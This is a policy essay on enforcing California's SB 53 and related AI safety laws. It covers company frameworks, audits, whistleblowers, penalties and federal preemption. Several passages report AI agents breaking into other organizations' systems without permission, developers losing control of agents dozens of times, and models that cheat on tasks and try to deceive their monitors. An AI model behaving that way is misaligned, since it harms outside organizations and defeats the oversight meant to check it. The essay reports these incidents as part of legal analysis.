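It's less clear that a bad grade harms a company much. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect so that the law would apply to that document instead of its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises. Her description is hard to check because Anthropic has withdrawn the early versions of the framework.

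In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy too. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Sales might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept its promises, but customers didn't leave in large numbers.

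SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even when they concern a voluntary policy. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, it could face a penalty for the claim, though not for breaking the policy.

Strict promises can also give a company a reason to understate what its systems can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, explained that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a system dangerous could have forced the company to slow down. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company under that pressure might set easier tests without breaking its framework.

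A minimum standard for frameworks would reduce developers' incentive to write vague ones. If every large developer had to promise at least ten days of outside testing, Company B would also have a specific commitment it could breach, and Company A would take on less extra legal risk by promising 20 days.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests. The card says this classification meant "activating the associated safeguards".

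The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI broke SB 53 if its framework required these safeguards and the company didn't have them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified that a model needs these safeguards only if it has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's indirect tests and internal experts indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

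Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the safeguards may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

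A court would have to answer up to three questions:

| Question | Evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did High cyber capability alone require the safeguards? | The framework's text | OpenAI wrote the text and calls it ambiguous |
| If not, did the model have long-range autonomy? | Test results and expert opinion | No agreed measure exists |
| Which safeguards did OpenAI have, and from what date? | Internal records | Outsiders can't see them |

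The clarification in the system card would help OpenAI more against a claim of misleading the public than against a claim of violating its framework. Readers of the card could see how the company interpreted its promise, but if the promise required more, publishing a narrower interpretation wouldn't fulfill it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no known public ruling on the allegation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

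Lawmakers could make such cases easier to decide by having courts interpret unclear terms in a framework against the developer that wrote it, as they sometimes do with contracts. They could also require developers to publish any clarification in the framework before releasing a model that depends on that clarification. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, but some might respond by promising less, so these rules would work best alongside a minimum standard.

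### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major court case against a frontier developer over rogue agents relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He contrasts the company's promises with models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them, according to the complaint as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking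 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The other claim is public nuisance, which concerns conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rely on a violation of another law. SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the whole case. Mission Local reported that a state official had already testified that the break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. And SB 53 penalizes missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and broken promises rather than unsafe testing itself, so a company that had promised little about its test environments might not have violated it.

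The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to add monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

The investigation may also have revealed more than SB 53's incident reports did. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office had sent the company an investigative subpoena, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI still hasn't answered some of the office's detailed questions. A regulator that could routinely demand this information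 wouldn't have to wait for a famous incident to request it.

OpenAI says that the suit singles it out, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The court hasn't ruled on either claim. If California wins, companies will have a strong reason to test more carefully, but the ruling won't give readers standardized information about their models.

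Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes Newsom should have chosen the stronger earlier bill, SB 1047. Other states had even less law to rely on. In August, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states wanted answers about the break-in (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

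### What an audit can establish

A yearly audit could find problems without waiting for an incident or a lawsuit. Illinois will require large developers to have one from 2028. How useful an audit is depends on whether the auditor checks that the company followed its own rules or that its model is safe.

| | Audit of compliance | Audit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company do what its framework promised? | Is the remaining danger acceptable? |
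| Standard | The company's framework | A standard written by someone else |
| Evidence | Test records, approvals and dates | New tests of the model and its safeguards |
| A good result can still hide | A weak framework | A danger nobody tested for |

Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing biological risk with a ten-question quiz. The auditor finds that the company ran the quiz, recorded the score correctly and got the required approval. The company passes its compliance audit, but the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

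Gallagher makes the same objection about Anthropic. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. In financial auditing, by contrast, the accounting rules come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than from the companies being audited.

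Gallagher suggests an AI equivalent based on work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low risk that a model helps novices make weapons, and license competing private bodies to develop methods for achieving them. This would let experts update the methods without waiting for a legislature. But if companies could choose which body oversaw them, the bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would need to check their work.

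Dean Ball argues that SB 53 is right to leave out detailed rules because AI changes so fast. But the speed of change doesn't show that each company should write the only standard its auditor applies.

Compliance audits are still useful. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with access to internal records could have established which safeguards were in place on the release date. An audit can also deter a company from claiming it ran a test that it skipped.

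### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem among 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

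Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment system mattered by itself. An inspector can check an emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, but two AI experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, which would probably give a lenient auditor more room to favor a client.

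The conflict-of-interest rules in SB 813 and AB 1405, California's September 2026 laws on AI auditors, deal with part of this problem. But they presumably don't treat an ordinary audit fee as a conflict, or no company could hire an auditor. Illinois could go further by charging large developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the work.

Auditors' independence is harder to ensure because there are so few experts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose in their Carnegie study that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state needs people who understand the companies. But an auditor might go easier on a company that could be its next employer, so independence rules should cover job offers as well as fees.

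### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, outside experts who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

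An evaluator inside the company can see things that a yearly auditor would miss. If engineers switched off a monitoring system for a few days to finish a training run, an embedded evaluator might notice while it was off, but an auditor who came six months later would have to find the gap in the records. Embedded evaluators could also test models during internal use, before the company has to publish a report.

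Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see problems the way the company does. The company could also limit what they see or publish. At a minimum, it should disclose who chooses and pays the evaluators, which systems they can inspect without asking, whether they can contact regulators directly, and whether the company can end the arrangement after a critical finding.

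The promises were voluntary, so a company could end its arrangement with evaluators. If the company wrote that arrangement into its SB 53 framework, it would have to comply until it changed the framework. The incentive to promise less applies here too, because a company whose framework gave evaluators broad access would have more commitments to breach than one whose framework gave them none.

### Whistleblowers

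Employees are often the only people outside management who can tell that a report is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

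Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Employees can ask for a court order to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and may recover their legal fees if they win.

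Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a safety tester and an engineer on the payments team both learn that their company is about to use a dangerous model internally with weak controls. If this breaks no law, SB 53 protects the tester who reports it but not the engineer. California's general whistleblower law doesn't help the engineer either, because it covers only reports of illegal conduct. Contractors who test models may also fall outside the definition, although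 they can know as much as the staff.

SB 53 doesn't list journalists or the public among the recipients of protected reports either. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, but it will combine and anonymize them, so readers won't be able to tell which company's staff raised concerns.

### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table treats a euro as equal to a dollar for simplicity.

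| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum per violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | $1 million | 0.0015% | $1.95 billion | 3% |
| Just over $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million | 3% |
| $200 million | None | 0% | $15 million | 7.5% |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. If such a company could avoid spending $20 million on a safeguard by breaking its framework once, it would still save $19 million after paying that penalty. Under the EU maximum, it would lose money on average if the chance of a fine were just over 1 percent. These are upper limits, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so actual fines may be much lower.

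New York's penalties are somewhat higher for repeat offenders. Governor Hochul announced the law in December 2025 with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the same company with $65 billion in revenue, $3 million is still less than 0.005 percent of that revenue.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a company published 12 model reports that each omitted the same two items, the state might count 12 violations or 24, for a maximum penalty of $12 million or $24 million. A framework breach that lasted 60 days might count as one violation or 60. The legislature should settle this, because the counting rule could affect the total penalty more than the amount per violation does.

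The penalty in the OpenAI case will also depend on how violations are counted. IBTimes UK reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court held the two named defendants responsible for 80 violations each, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

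The penalty section in SB 53 applies only to *large* frontier developers. Smaller developers still have duties, but the law sets no fine for breaking them. Birch, the invented lab with $200 million in revenue, could release a frontier model without a report and owe no fine under SB 53.

The state might still be able to sue Birch under the Unfair Competition Law, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. But Birch could argue that the legislature chose not to penalize smaller developers, and nobody knows how a court would rule. It would be simpler to set a lower maximum penalty for smaller developers, perhaps as a share of revenue, than to give them duties with no penalty.

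### How the design of a report affects enforcement

Common fields make omissions much easier to find. If every report has to state when testing ended, a clerk or a simple program can list the reports that lack a date. If reports have no fixed layout, an official has to read 200 pages and then decide whether a reference to "pre-release testing" is enough. Common fields also make false statements easier to prove, because they require specific answers such as dates instead of phrases like "extensive testing", which could mean almost anything.

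When a developer's duties depend on its tier, it can also dispute its tier before anyone examines its report. To fine a developer under SB 53, the Attorney General must establish how much computation it used and whether it and its affiliates exceeded $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A lab partly owned by a large technology company could spend months arguing that the company doesn't control it. Each developer should therefore have to declare its tier every year and keep the records that support the declaration. The state could then question the declaration before a breach, and penalize a false one even if the developer's model reports were accurate.

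Industry rules divide responsibility among regulators. In the earlier example of a faulty update that affected a hospital and a bank, the two businesses' regulators might both lack the power to inspect Alder's training records, and each could reasonably conclude that someone else should act. The agency that receives model reports should therefore lead any investigation into the model and have the authority to share its findings with the other regulators.

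### Enforcement in Europe and Washington

The European Commission can check a report much more directly than California can. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate the developer's model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers for giving false or incomplete answers or refusing access, as well as for breaking their main duties.

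The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can begin with a private dialogue instead of a formal request for information, and it doesn't have to announce either. The lack of a public case against a company therefore doesn't show that the Commission is satisfied with the company's reports.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, an official confirmed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that lied about its safety tests. But it doesn't enforce the state reporting laws, and a company that reports very little hasn't necessarily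 deceived anyone.

The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a signatory could skip its audit without breaking the law, though it might break the law if it told customers that it had passed one.

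### One national standard or several state laws

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Gallagher points out that the proposals contained no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress adopted the proposals as written, American developers could lose their legal duty to report rather than gain a uniform one.

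The executive order against state AI laws can't repeal SB 53 by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and the rest of the Act stays in force if a court strikes down one part.

There is a good case for a single national standard. Frontier models are available across the country, and a company gains little from reporting the same incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another. A common federal form would also let readers compare all American developers. Federal agencies could check certain claims better than a state emergency office because they know more about weapons and foreign hackers, partly from classified sources.

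One argument for state laws is that California has had a reporting duty in force since January 2026, while Congress hasn't passed one. States can also try different designs, and the Carnegie study argues that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. If Illinois's audits uncover false reports that California missed, Congress will have a reason to require audits. A state attorney general could still act if a federal regulator lacked staff or didn't want to.

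Large developers may support stricter rules for mixed reasons. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026 asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stronger rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. The same could be true of a federal standard, so the burden on smaller developers deserves attention regardless of who proposes it.

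Congress could get most of the benefits of both approaches by setting a national minimum. Every developer would complete the same core form, and states could enforce it and ask for more. A company might have to add a two-page supplement for Illinois, but readers could still compare the core answers across companies. If Congress instead set a maximum, what the federal form asked would matter much more, because no state could add a question that the federal drafters had forgotten.

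A federal law should also state what happens to earlier violations. If it replaced SB 53 without addressing them, a company that made a false statement in 2026 might argue that California could no longer penalize it.
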